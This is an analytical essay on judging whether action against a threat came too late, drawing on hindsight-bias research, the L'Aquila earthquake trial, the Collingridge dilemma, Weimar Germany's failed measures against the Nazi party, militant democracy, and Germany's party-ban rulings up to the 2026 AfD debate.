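# Acting too late: historical cases and how to judge when a threat should have been stopped

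## What "too late" means, and how hindsight distorts the judgement

After a disaster, people usually look for the date by which somebody should have acted. For the April 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, in central Italy, that date seemed to be 31 March. A group of scientists and a government official met that day to assess months of small tremors in the city, and they raised no alarm. Six days later a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed about 300 people. In October 2012 an Italian court convicted the group of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, sentenced them to six years in jail, and ordered them to pay 7.8 million euros in damages. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein et al., 2016) attributes the verdict to hindsight. It argues that the scientists had made an educated guess about an uncertain future, and that the court judged them as if they had known what became clear only after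 the earthquake. An appeals court later cleared the scientists, though not the official.

People judge much larger dangers the same way, asking when Germans could still have stopped Hitler, or why governments took so long to act on cigarettes and leaded petrol. In these arguments, "too late" sometimes means that nobody acted until the harm had begun, and sometimes that no action could have worked any more. Four dates help to separate these meanings. They all concern an intervention, which is a deliberate step by a state, institution or group to stop, slow or restrict a threat.

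| Date | Definition | At L'Aquila |
|---|---|---|
| Warning date | When people who could act first had credible evidence of the danger | Doubtful: most swarms of small tremors die away without a large earthquake |
| Justified date | When what people knew at the time was enough to warrant action; often in dispute | 31 March, in the trial court's view; never, for those who hold that nobody can forecast an earthquake |
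| Action date | When somebody took effective action | None before the earthquake |
| Point of no return | The moment after which no available action could prevent the outcome | The last hours of the night, for people asleep in weak buildings |

Most disputes are about the gap between the date of the warning and the date when intervention became justified. A single credible report may be enough to require an official to investigate further, but not enough to justify a ban. How much evidence is enough depends on how much harm or expense the intervention would cause and whether it can be undone.

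The point of no return depends on which outcome you want to prevent. Nobody could have stopped the earthquake, but even on the last night residents could have protected themselves by sleeping outdoors. The point can also come well before any harm is visible. A ship passes it when it no longer has room to turn, even if the rock is still some way ahead. Intervening after that point may still be worthwhile, because it can limit damage that can no longer be prevented entirely.

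### What "they should have acted sooner" claims

Someone who says "they should have acted sooner" is claiming that the danger was knowable at the time, that somebody had a workable option, and that taking it would have led to a better outcome. The third claim is a counterfactual, meaning it is about what would have happened had someone acted differently. People who can prove one of these claims often take the other two for granted, but any of them can be false while the others are true.

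The judgement that action came too late at L'Aquila is weakest on whether the danger could have been known in advance. People could have been moved out of old buildings, and doing so on the night of the earthquake would have saved lives. But critics have to show that anyone had good reason to single out that week.

Now suppose that health officials have solid evidence against a product and that a ban would save thousands of people, but no law lets them impose one and the legislature refuses to pass such a law. The danger is knowable and a ban would help, but the officials have no workable action, so their knowledge alone doesn't make them responsible for the delay. The complaint that action came too late may still be fair against the legislature, which could give them the power to act.

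The claim that earlier action would have worked can also be wrong. A government may see that a violent movement is growing and have the legal power to dissolve it, but the ban may still give the movement a grievance and more members under a new name. Historians can argue about such a case for decades, since nobody can test what would have happened otherwise. This is also the claim that critics most often make without arguing for it, perhaps because almost any alternative looks better once they know about the disaster.

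### Judging a danger after the outcome is known

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, described three experiments that first measured this bias directly.

Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event that they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in November 1814, and another a near-riot in Atlanta in July 1967. Two more came from psychotherapy case reports. Every student saw the same four possible outcomes and gave each a probability "in the light of the information appearing in the passage". One group read only the passage. For four other groups Fischhoff added a final sentence reporting one of the outcomes as what had really happened,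 so that three groups in every four read a false ending. In one run of the Gurkha experiment, with about 20 students to a group, the averages came out like this:

| Ending | Probability from students who read no ending | Probability from students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true one) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
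| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students who read an ending judged it more likely than students who read none did, whichever ending it was, in all 24 comparisons across the events. The increase averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. Reporting an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had looked improbable.

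The outcome students were given also affected how relevant they found the evidence. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read of a British victory rated this detail 5.78 on a seven-point scale of relevance, against 4.11 among those who read of a Gurkha victory. Fischhoff connected this with Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of the attack on Pearl Harbor, which observed that a signal is always clear after the event but full of conflicting meanings before it. In *Hindsight bias*, a later introduction to his work, Fischhoff credited her book with showing how critics came to blame the Navy commander, Kimmel, for missing signals that were buried in noise.

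An army's victory is some evidence that it was likely to win, so the students may simply have been learning from the outcome, and Fischhoff granted that there is no way to prove the right probability for a unique war. His other two experiments avoid this problem by asking questions that have right answers. In one, students who had read an ending had to answer as they would have without it. In the other, they had to guess how students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered. Both times they overestimated the probability of the ending they had read, by 9.2 and 8.7 points on average, barely less than students who had not been asked to set the ending aside. People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague collected predictions about them. Months later, the same people remembered giving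 higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

Recent replications have given mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, reran the experiment in which students try to ignore the ending. They found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants, according to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online register of replications. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. FORRT lists a second failed replication, but its summary matches the Brazilian one almost word for word, so the two may well be the same study. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain when people read a short text about an obscure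 war that means nothing to them.

The evidence from more realistic settings is harder to dismiss. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked some participants, as if at an administrative hearing, whether a city should take precautions against a flood that might damage a riverside property. Other participants read parallel materials as jurors after the flood had happened. At the hearing, 24% wanted the city to hire bridge tenders for the winter, and the rest thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Among the jurors, 56.9% said the city was negligent not to have hired them (Temple Law School, *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*). The jurors' figure combines two groups, and Kamin and Rachlinski had altered the task for one of them to weaken the effect of hindsight.

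*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (Fischhoff, 2025) reports that the bias appears in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings. Fischhoff discovered the bias, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but his practical conclusion is modest. He concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it. For a historical case, this means using documents written before the outcome to decide when action became justified, including documents that pointed to a different outcome.

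### Judging a decision by its result

Knowing the result also changes how people judge a decision, even when the odds are undisputed. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described a man of 55 with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician goes ahead with the operation. Twenty American undergraduates rated the quality of the thinking behind this and other medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's choice averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said that results should not count, although all seven had taken them into account in their own ratings.

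Another medical case is closer to the complaint that somebody acted too late. A woman has a 5% chance of a curable cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it at once only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers and give a false alarm in 20% of healthy women. Among 1,000 such women, 50 have cancer and 40 of them test positive, but so do 190 of the 950 who are healthy. About 17% of the women who test positive (40 of 230) therefore have cancer. That is below the threshold, so the X-ray could not have changed the physician's decision, and skipping it was right. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated skipping it at −1.0 when the woman turned out healthy and at −9.3 when she turned out to have cancer. They were blaming the physician for omitting a test that would have made no difference. When Baron and Hershey ran the case again with other students,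 the gap almost closed (−10.5 against −11.0), so this result is fragile.

The effect was stronger with money. Students judged a man's choice between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. They rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have failed, but only 9.3 if it would have succeeded. Anyone who criticises a government for holding back is likewise judging a cautious choice by what the alternative would have achieved.

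Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one result. People rated the decision much higher after success (1.78 on average) than after failure (0.68). The gap held even among the 44 people who said that results should not count. Most of the others thought results should count, which suggests that the public does not share the decision analysts' view. The replication covers only one medical story. No group judged the decision without knowing the result, so the study cannot show whether people give too much credit after success or too much blame after failure.

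Still, outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey accept that when the person judging a decision does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad outcome is a reason to suspect a bad decision. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts have no consistent way of deciding when an outcome is evidence about the conduct behind it. Such evidence is particularly relevant to harmful industries, because a company may have had test results that the public never saw. Once the company's files are open, they are better evidence than the outcome.

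### Which cases become famous

The historical record overrepresents missed warnings, where somebody signalled a real danger and no adequate action followed, compared with false alarms, where somebody acted against a danger that turned out small or absent. Missed warnings end in disasters, which get inquiries and books. As Baron and Hershey remark, we rarely set up a commission to study a policy that turned out well.

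An invented example illustrates how this can mislead. Suppose that authorities receive 100 equally credible warnings, of which 10 concern real dangers. They cannot tell which, so they act on 20, including 2 of the real ones. They prevent those two disasters, but the other eight happen, and an investigator later finds an ignored warning behind each. The investigator never sees the other 72 ignored warnings, because nothing came of them, and could easily conclude that warnings of this sort deserve belief, although nine in ten were mistaken.

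No disaster followed any of the 20 interventions. Two of them prevented one and 18 were false alarms, but it is hard to tell from outside which were which, and a critic can describe all 20 as expensive panics. Any list of alleged false alarms therefore needs checking case by case, to see whether the danger was absent or the action removed it.

Early action looks wiser than it is because missed warnings become famous, and more wasteful than it is because people don't see the disasters it prevents. There is no reason to expect these two distortions to cancel out. It is difficult to say how strong either one is, since a proper count would have to include all the warnings that nobody recorded.

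### The Collingridge dilemma

New technologies pose a difficulty that better judgement would not remove. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become slow and expensive because of entrenchment, the growth of investments, habits, interests and dependence that make a technology hard to remove. In terms of the four dates, the evidence that would settle the justified date tends to arrive as the point of no return approaches. Economists have built formal models of the trade-off between waiting to learn more and acting before change becomes more expensive.

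*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025), which uses the dilemma to defend the European Union's AI law, points out that Collingridge did not think it insurmountable, though people often cite it as a reason for despair. His answer was to keep decisions correctable. Since nobody can foresee a technology's effects, he argued, people should prefer technologies they can alter later, introduce them in steps small enough to learn from, and limit the consequences of a mistake. He also wanted many people to share the power to decide. A holding measure, meaning a limited and reversible step that keeps a threat from growing while people gather evidence, follows the same reasoning.

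This works well where mistakes become apparent quickly and do limited damage. It helps less when the effects take decades to appear, because a step can look harmless for long enough to become entrenched. It does not help if the first serious mistake is irreversible.

Collingridge's way of posing the problem is also open to the objection that harms are sometimes foreseeable early. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, says in its account of the dilemma that the consequences of a new technology may at first be poorly known, or may be known "only by those closely involved in development work". In the second case, the public is ignorant because somebody has kept the information from it, and a government can demand disclosure or independent tests long before the technology is in wide use. Scientists objected to leaded petrol within a few years of its first sale, so ignorance is at best part of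 the explanation for that delay. But hindsight can distort this objection too. Almost every new technology has had early critics, and anyone who says that one of them was plainly right has to show what distinguished that warning, at the time, from the others that came to nothing.

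## Germany, 1922 to 1933: the Nazi party and the laws that could have stopped it

The Nazi party was a recognizable threat by November 1923, when it tried to overthrow the German government by force. A court convicted its leader, Adolf Hitler, of high treason, but he became chancellor less than ten years later. In the years between, German authorities had several opportunities to use their legal powers to stop him.

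The Weimar Republic, the democracy Germans founded after their defeat in 1918, was a federation. Its states ran the police and most of the courts, so one state could ban the Nazi party while a neighbouring state protected it.

### A ban, a putsch and a short sentence

In June 1922 right-wing terrorists murdered the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau. Within weeks parliament passed a law for the protection of the republic, which allowed the authorities to dissolve hostile associations, ban meetings and newspapers, and try offenders in a special court in Leipzig. Prussia, which had about three-fifths of Germany's population, banned the Nazi party that November, and several smaller states also acted against it. But the party's stronghold was Bavaria, whose government resisted the law. Karl Loewenstein was a constitutional lawyer who lost his post in Munich in 1933 and went to teach in the United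 States. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937), he wrote that Bavaria openly defied the law and that "hyper-legalistic, or even mutinous, courts" blunted it from the beginning.

On 8 and 9 November 1923 Hitler and his armed followers tried to seize power in Munich, and the police stopped them with gunfire. Two weeks later the army's commander, who held emergency powers, banned the Nazi party throughout Germany. The authorities now knew that the party intended to take power by force, and they had Hitler in custody.

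The 1922 law required treason cases to be tried in Leipzig, but Bavaria insisted on trying Hitler in Munich. Some Bavarian leaders had been plotting against the government in Berlin and did not want a court elsewhere to examine this. The Munich judges let Hitler speak for hours. In April 1924 they sentenced him to five years in prison, the legal minimum, with the prospect of parole after six months, although he was already on probation for an earlier offence. The law also required them to deport any foreigner convicted of treason. Hitler was an Austrian citizen, but the judges decided that the rule should not apply to a man who thought and felt as a German. The Munich police and the prosecutor opposed his early release, but he left prison on 20 December 1924.

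If Hitler had served his full term, he would have stayed in prison until about the end of the decade. His followers quarrelled while he was in prison, and the alliance they ran with in parliamentary elections fell from 6.5% of the vote in May 1924 to 3.0% in December. This is some evidence that the party needed him. Deporting him is a less promising alternative than it seems, because Austria refused to take him back.

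Bavaria kept its own ban on the party until February 1925. Hitler visited the state's premier, Heinrich Held, and promised to respect the law. Held reportedly said that the wild beast was tamed. Hitler's first speech after the ban ended was so threatening that Bavaria banned him from speaking in public less than two weeks later, and Prussia and other states did the same. These bans were a temporary restraint, which Bavaria lifted in 1927 and Prussia in 1928, when the party seemed to have lost its strength.

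| National election | Nazi share of the vote | Seats | Restraints at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | 12 of 491 | Prussia still forbade Hitler to speak in public |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | 107 of 577 | Prussia barred its civil servants from the party |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | 230 of 608 | The government had just lifted its ban on the stormtroopers |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 196 of 584 | No ban on the party or the stormtroopers |

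The officials who relaxed these measures before 1929 could reasonably argue that the economy was recovering and that the party had only 2.6% of the vote. The best argument at the time for keeping the restrictions was that the party's leader had already attempted a coup. That would have justified keeping him in prison, but it less clearly justified a permanent ban on everyone who followed him.

### Prussia's case against the party in 1930

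The argument that the party was harmless became much weaker in 1930. In January a Nazi became interior minister of the state of Thuringia. In June Prussia barred its civil servants from membership of the party, and in August its interior ministry completed a long memorandum arguing that the party was a treasonable organisation whose members could be prosecuted. Officials had collected the leaders' speeches and publications, and concluded from them that the promise to take power legally was a tactic. They reached this conclusion before the September election made the Nazis the second-largest party in parliament, so it does not depend on hindsight. On their evidence, action against the whole party was justified from the summer of 1930 at the latest.

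Prussia could police only its own territory. A treason case depended on the national government and the chief prosecutor in Leipzig, and neither acted on the memorandum. In cabinet that December, the chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, warned against repeating the methods that had failed against the Social Democrats before the war. He meant the law that had suppressed socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890, after which the Social Democrats came back stronger.

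Hitler had meanwhile given those who wanted to wait a reason to do so. In September 1930, testifying at the trial of three army officers accused of spreading Nazi propaganda, he swore that his party would come to power only by legal means, and added that heads would roll afterwards. Loewenstein wrote that this was by then the normal method of fascist parties, which "officially annexed" legality because it was the main principle of democracy. In November 1931 the police obtained a plan written by a Nazi official in Hesse. If the party took control after a Communist revolt, it would rule by decree and punish disobedience with death. The supreme court dropped the resulting treason case a year later.

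The legal defences also weakened as the party grew. The 1922 law lapsed in 1929, and Loewenstein called the version that parliament passed in 1930 "insipid and feeble". He noted that after the September election, no constitutional amendment could pass without the votes of the people it was directed against. The Nazis, Communists and right-wing German Nationalists together held 225 of the 577 seats, more than the third needed to block one.

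### Two months without stormtroopers

By the spring of 1932 the stormtroopers, the party's uniformed private army, had roughly 400,000 men, while the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000. In March Prussian police searched party offices and found signs that the stormtroopers were preparing to take control if Hitler won the presidential election. The states urged Wilhelm Groener, minister of both defence and the interior, to act. On 13 April, three days after Paul von Hindenburg beat Hitler in the election, an emergency decree dissolved the stormtroopers throughout Germany.

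The decree lasted two months. General Kurt von Schleicher, the defence ministry's chief political officer, hoped to use the Nazis rather than fight them, and he brought it down. He undermined Groener and then Brüning, and promised Hitler an end to the ban and a new election if the Nazis would tolerate the next government. Franz von Papen, the new chancellor, kept both promises. In place of the ban, his government required associations whose members marched in formation to submit their by-laws to the interior minister, a rule that Loewenstein thought read "like a travesty of law". Loewenstein also thought the original decree, which he described as a ban on political uniforms, was unenforceable because the states that had to enforce it had governments with such different politics.

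Street fighting killed about a hundred people in Prussia over the next five weeks. On 20 July Papen cited the disorder as his reason for deposing the Prussian government by emergency decree. This took the country's largest police force from the politicians most willing to use it against the Nazis and put it under his control. Eleven days later the party won 37.3% of the vote.

Lifting the ban on the stormtroopers was the hardest decision before 1933 to excuse. In imposing the ban, Groener had already established that the danger was real and that the state had the power to act, but Papen's government reversed it in a political bargain. It is unclear whether a longer ban would have worked. The stormtroopers kept in touch during the two months it lasted, sometimes as sports clubs, and that was too short a time to wear them down.

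### The party loses votes and takes power

In the election of 6 November 1932 the Nazis lost two million votes and 34 seats. In Thuringia's local elections a month later their vote was about 40% below its July level. The party was in debt, and Gregor Strasser, who had built its organisation, resigned his offices in December. On New Year's Day 1933 the *Frankfurter Zeitung*, a leading liberal newspaper, announced that the Nazi assault on the democratic state had been repulsed. The British political scientist Harold Laski expected Hitler to end up as an old man in a Bavarian village, telling stories in a beer garden.

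These writers had read the election results correctly, but the results no longer decided who governed. Since 1930 chancellors had ruled through the president's emergency powers, usually without a majority in parliament, so a few men around Hindenburg could give office to a party that was losing voters. Papen, who had lost the chancellorship to Schleicher in December, wanted to return to government. He met Hitler on 4 January 1933 and over the following weeks put together a cabinet with Hitler as chancellor and only two other Nazis, believing the conservatives would control him. Hindenburg appointed this cabinet on 30 January.

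Hindenburg could have prevented Hitler's appointment without a new law or a court by refusing him the chancellorship, as he had in August and November 1932 for fear of a party dictatorship. The historian Henry Ashby Turner argued in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996) that the outcome was avoidable to the very end and that the most likely alternative was a military government under Schleicher. Nobody can test that, and a military government would have had its own victims. But if Turner is right, the point of no return came no earlier than 30 January 1933, and the final chance to stop Hitler was also among the easiest. By the end of March, an emergency decree had suspended civil liberties and parliament had given Hitler the power to make laws. After that, only the army could have removed him, or foreign governments once he began to threaten his neighbours.

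### Loewenstein's "militant democracy"

Loewenstein drew a general lesson from all this in 1937, while fascist movements were still growing in other countries. He argued that none of the usual explanations covered all the movements. France and Belgium had not lost a war and had long experience of self-government, and little acute misery remained in Belgium, yet he thought those two countries were the most exposed. He concluded that the movements shared a technique for gaining power. They used the rights that democracy guaranteed to everyone to make democracy unworkable, and he called the mechanism of democracy "the Trojan horse by which the enemy enters the city". They also built uniformed private armies and repeated simple accusations against a few targets.

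Karl Loewenstein reasoned that a state could defeat fascist techniques with counter-techniques. If fascists depend on uniforms and party armies, it can ban both. Democracies had restricted rights to survive the First World War, and he thought they were at war again. "Democracy must become militant," he wrote, even if that meant violating its own principles for a while. In his second article, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (1937), he said that the right moment for such laws was shortly after Hitler's takeover, and that countries that delayed found fascist movements harder and harder to subdue.

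He illustrated this with four countries before the outcome in any of them was known, so later events are a fair test.

| Country | What Loewenstein reported in 1937 | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | The president used anti-Communist laws to crush a right-wing revolt in 1932 | Finland remained a democracy |
| Estonia | The president banned a fascist movement and suspended constitutional government, supposedly for a time | Free party politics had not returned when the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940 |
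| Austria | The chancellor banned Nazis and Communists, then crushed the loyal Socialists and set up a one-party state | Germany annexed the country in 1938 |
| Czechoslovakia | A 1933 law let the government dissolve subversive parties, subject to review by a court | Democracy survived until Germany broke up the country in 1938 and 1939 |

Loewenstein counted Estonia as a success and Austria as a failure, but in both countries the government that banned the extremists went on to end democracy. Czechoslovakia is better evidence for his argument. Almost 70% of its German minority voted in 1935 for Konrad Henlein's party, the successor to the banned Nazis, so the law had not made them loyal. But it kept the party from building a private army, and Loewenstein correctly judged that only a rebellion backed from abroad could now overturn the state.

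### Finland and Belgium

The fascist parties of Sweden, Norway and Denmark were tiny, so their failure does not prove that laws against them worked. *Defending Democracy* (2005), by the political scientist Giovanni Capoccia, instead compared countries where extremists were strong enough to be dangerous. Democracy survived its internal enemies in Finland, Belgium and Czechoslovakia, and collapsed in Italy and Germany. Capoccia attributed the difference largely to heads of state and to the mainstream parties closest to the extremists, which could have gained by allying with them. Where democracy survived, these leaders and parties turned against the extremists, restricted them by law, and tried to win back their more moderate followers.

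In Finland, the Lapua movement intimidated parliament into outlawing the Communists in 1930. It then targeted the constitutional government. The president, Pehr Evind Svinhufvud, was a conservative who owed his rise partly to the movement. But when it attempted an armed rising at Mäntsälä in 1932, he turned the laws it had demanded against the Communists on the movement itself, and the rising collapsed. Parliament then banned party armies in 1933 and political uniforms in 1934. The movement's followers could still run for parliament as an ordinary party, but according to Loewenstein that party became "of scant importance".

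The Belgian movement, Rex, won more than 10% of the vote and 21 seats in May 1936, mostly taken from the Catholics and Liberals. Its leader, Léon Degrelle, then forced a by-election in Brussels in April 1937. The prime minister, Paul van Zeeland, ran against him as the single candidate of the main parties, including the Catholics, and won about three-quarters of the vote. Rex lost most of its seats at the next general election, in 1939.

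Unlike the Belgian Catholics, who were in the same position, the German Nationalists campaigned alongside Hitler from 1929 and joined his cabinet in 1933. Hindenburg, a conservative president like Svinhufvud, had at least as much legal power, but he used it to appoint Hitler chancellor after being asked to keep him out.

The comparison is limited because neither Rex nor Lapua came near the Nazis' 37% of the vote or operated in a country with six million unemployed. Belgians and Finns may have contained these movements by acting while the movements were small. But the movements may also have been small because conditions never favoured them, in which case a weaker response would have been enough.

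### Three objections

One objection to all these proposals is that Germany had enough law but lacked people willing to apply it. Judges sympathised with nationalist defendants, and officers wanted the stormtroopers as a reserve for a future army. Loewenstein admitted that the army and big business "secretly connived at National Socialism", and that no government dared to seize the party armies' illegal weapons, because hiding arms from the victors of 1918 counted as patriotic. The objection is a strong argument against the idea that a better statute in 1922 would have saved the republic, but it doesn't excuse the men who had the power to enforce the law. It also applies much less to Prussia, where Social Democrats and their allies ran the interior ministry and most of the police until Papen removed them.

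Brüning objected that bans do not work, and the Nazis' history gives this some support. The party survived the Prussian ban of 1922 and the national ban of 1923, and its followers entered parliament under another name in 1924. However, the national ban lasted only about three months. Loewenstein tried to answer the general objection by arguing that socialism had survived suppression because it was an idea, while fascism was only a technique. This is his weakest argument, because many Nazis sincerely believed in what they were fighting for. He could more safely have argued that a ban can dissolve a private army without changing anyone's mind.

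By 1932 banning the whole party was also dangerous. In early December an army officer told the cabinet that a war game suggested the army could not hold the country if Nazis and Communists rose up together. Loewenstein wrote that the state's response to a party army "usually comes too late and is paralyzed by fear of civil war".

The objection about emergency powers is the most serious, because it implies that Loewenstein's remedy helped cause the disaster. Groener used an article of the constitution to dissolve the stormtroopers in April 1932. Papen used the same article against Prussia in July, and Hitler used it to abolish civil liberties the following February. Because Papen had seized control of the Prussian police, Hermann Göring, one of the two Nazis besides Hitler in the new cabinet, could take command of them in 1933. I-CONnect's *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy* argues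 more generally that relying on such powers assumes a benevolent government, and that democracies today are more likely to decay by small legal steps than to fall to an openly fascist party. The Loop's *Democratising militant democracy?* objects that Loewenstein never properly justified using authoritarian means, and Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained or militant*, argues that his model can itself damage democracy.

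These critics are right about powers that a government can use on its own authority. Their objection applies less to a law that leaves the decision to an independent court. West Germany's 1949 constitution, for example, allowed only the Federal Constitutional Court to ban a party.

### Too weak to ban: the NPD ruling of 2017

The court has banned two parties, the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952 and the Communist Party of Germany in 1956. It has twice declined to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party founded in 1964. The first application, in 2001, failed chiefly because the intelligence services had informants among the party's leaders, as Theil (2017) explains in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, applied again in 2013.

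The court gave its reasons for refusing to ban the NPD in *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017). It found that the party wanted to replace the constitutional order with an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, an aim that violated human dignity. It also found that the party resembled National Socialism and was working systematically towards its goal. The judges still voted unanimously against a ban. To be banned under the constitution, a party must "seek" to undermine or abolish the democratic order, and the court read two requirements into that word. The party must actively work towards its aims, and there must be "specific and weighty indications" that make its success at least appear possible, a requirement the court calls potentiality.

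The NPD failed this part of the test. It had fewer than 6,000 members and one seat in the European Parliament, it had never secured a lasting place in a state parliament, and no other party would form a coalition with it. It had come to dominate one tiny village, Jamel. The judges acknowledged that its supporters sometimes frightened people, but left such intimidation to the police and the criminal courts.

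This reversed the court's 1956 standard, which allowed it to ban the Communists even if they had no prospect of success in the foreseeable future. The new rule protects political freedom, since a state that may ban parties with no chance of success can ban almost any radical group. Christoph Heubner of the International Auschwitz Committee, speaking for survivors who disagreed, called the ruling a tragic day for "robust democracy" in the committee's statement *NPD prohibition procedure* (2017).

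| Party | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist Reich Party | 11% in Lower Saxony in 1951 | Banned in 1952 |
| Communist Party | 2.2% nationally in 1953 | Banned in 1956, under the old standard |
| NPD | Fewer than 6,000 members | Not banned in 2017, because it was too weak |
| Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) | 43.8% in Saxony-Anhalt in 2026 | No application by early December 2026 |

Under the 2017 test, the state must wait until a hostile party has some chance of success. The test sets no size above which a party cannot be banned, and the court expressly refused to weigh whether a ban would be proportionate. The upper limit is political, because as a party grows, a ban deprives more voters of their choice and may provoke more disorder, and the politicians who would have to apply for it become more hesitant. The party may also enter state governments, which control police forces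 and vote in the Bundesrat.

The Nazi party shows how little time can pass between a party being too small to ban and too large to ban. In 1928, with 2.6% of the vote, it could have argued much as the NPD did that it was too small to be a threat, although its earlier attempted coup and its violence would have counted against it. After the September 1930 election that defence would have been hopeless, but Hitler was chancellor 28 months later. The second NPD case took just over three years. At that pace, an application filed the day after the 1930 election would still have been before the judges when he took office. The court has worked faster, banning the Socialist Reich Party in under a year.

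### The AfD dispute in late 2026

The AfD, a party to the right of the Christian Democrats, won about a fifth of the vote in the national election of February 2025. In the state election in Saxony-Anhalt on 6 September 2026, it took 43.8% of the vote and 39 of 83 seats, according to Infokava's *AfD could lead a German state for the first time*. The party's potential to achieve its aims is therefore no longer the main difficulty in seeking a ban. The dispute is whether the party as a whole wants to abolish the democratic order, and whether applying for a ban is wise.

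In May 2025 the domestic intelligence service classified the whole AfD as a confirmed right-wing extremist organisation. dpa-AFX's *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the administrative court in Cologne largely granted the party's urgent application against the classification. The main hearing is due to begin on 10 March 2027.

Supporters of a ban on the AfD say that the evidence is already sufficient. A group of experts examined the party's programmes, its motions in parliament and its officials' statements, and rated the chances of an application for a ban as good, according to Abendzeitung's *Gutachten* (2026). In August at least 1,051 lawyers signed an open letter with the motto "act before it is too late", demanding proceedings without delay, as n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026)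 reported. Georg Maier, the Social Democratic interior minister of Thuringia, admits that he cannot be certain of success but considers an application a constitutional duty. He argues that waiting is already doing harm, because the party is gaining access to the institutions that monitor it. He points out that AfD members in Saxony-Anhalt already sit on the committee that oversees the state's intelligence service, as Deutschlandfunk's *SPD-Ressortchefs fordern Prüfung von AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026) reports.

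Opponents of applying for a ban include the federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, a conservative, who says that the other parties should defeat the AfD by governing well. His Christian Democratic colleague in Brandenburg, Jan Redmann, calls the debate a sign of helplessness because the classification of the national party is not yet settled, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Antrag auf AfD-Verbotsverfahren vor Innenministerkonferenz weiter umstritten* (2026). If an application failed, the party could also claim that the country's highest court had cleared it. In a May 2026 poll cited in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, 47% opposed a ban and 38% supported one.

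In n-tv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026), the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, and the premier of Baden-Württemberg, Cem Özdemir, call for a legal test of the AfD but do not expect a ban on the whole party.

Unlike the Nazi party in 1930, the AfD has no private army and has never attempted a coup, so the case against it rests much more on what its members say and propose. That makes it harder to say when a ban would be justified than it was for the Prussian officials, who faced a convicted traitor with his own stormtroopers. The comparison is stronger on timing, because supporters of a ban are right that the legal route is slow. If the Bundesrat applied in 2027 and the court took as long as it did over the NPD, the ruling would come in 2030, after the next regular national election.

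Meanwhile, the federal and state governments have taken smaller steps. The state interior ministers have dropped their unanimity rule so that a single AfD minister could not block decisions, and dpa-AFX reports that parliament has approved a reform that would let the intelligence services limit cooperation with individual states. Since 2017, the constitution has also allowed the court to cut off public funding to a party that seeks to abolish democracy, even if the party is too weak to ban. The court did this to the NPD's successor in 2024.

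As in Capoccia's cases, much depends on the neighbouring conservative party, here the Christian Democrats. The AfD's Ulrich Siegmund plans to stand for premier of Saxony-Anhalt on 8 December 2026. He needs 42 votes in the first two rounds, three more than his party has, but only a simple majority in a third. Fourteen of the fifteen Christian Democrats intend to leave the chamber during the first two rounds, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Siegmund und Angern treten an*. The ballot is secret, and according to Infokava, at least four members of other parties must have helped elect an AfD politician as speaker in October.

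## The Rhineland in 1936 and Munich in 1938: stopping Hitler from outside

After Hitler secured his power inside Germany, France and Britain could still restrain him from outside, and for some years treaties entitled them to do so. Critics usually name two occasions when France and Britain should have fought or threatened to. The first was in March 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland. The second was in September 1938, when Britain and France agreed at a conference in Munich to let him take part of Czechoslovakia.

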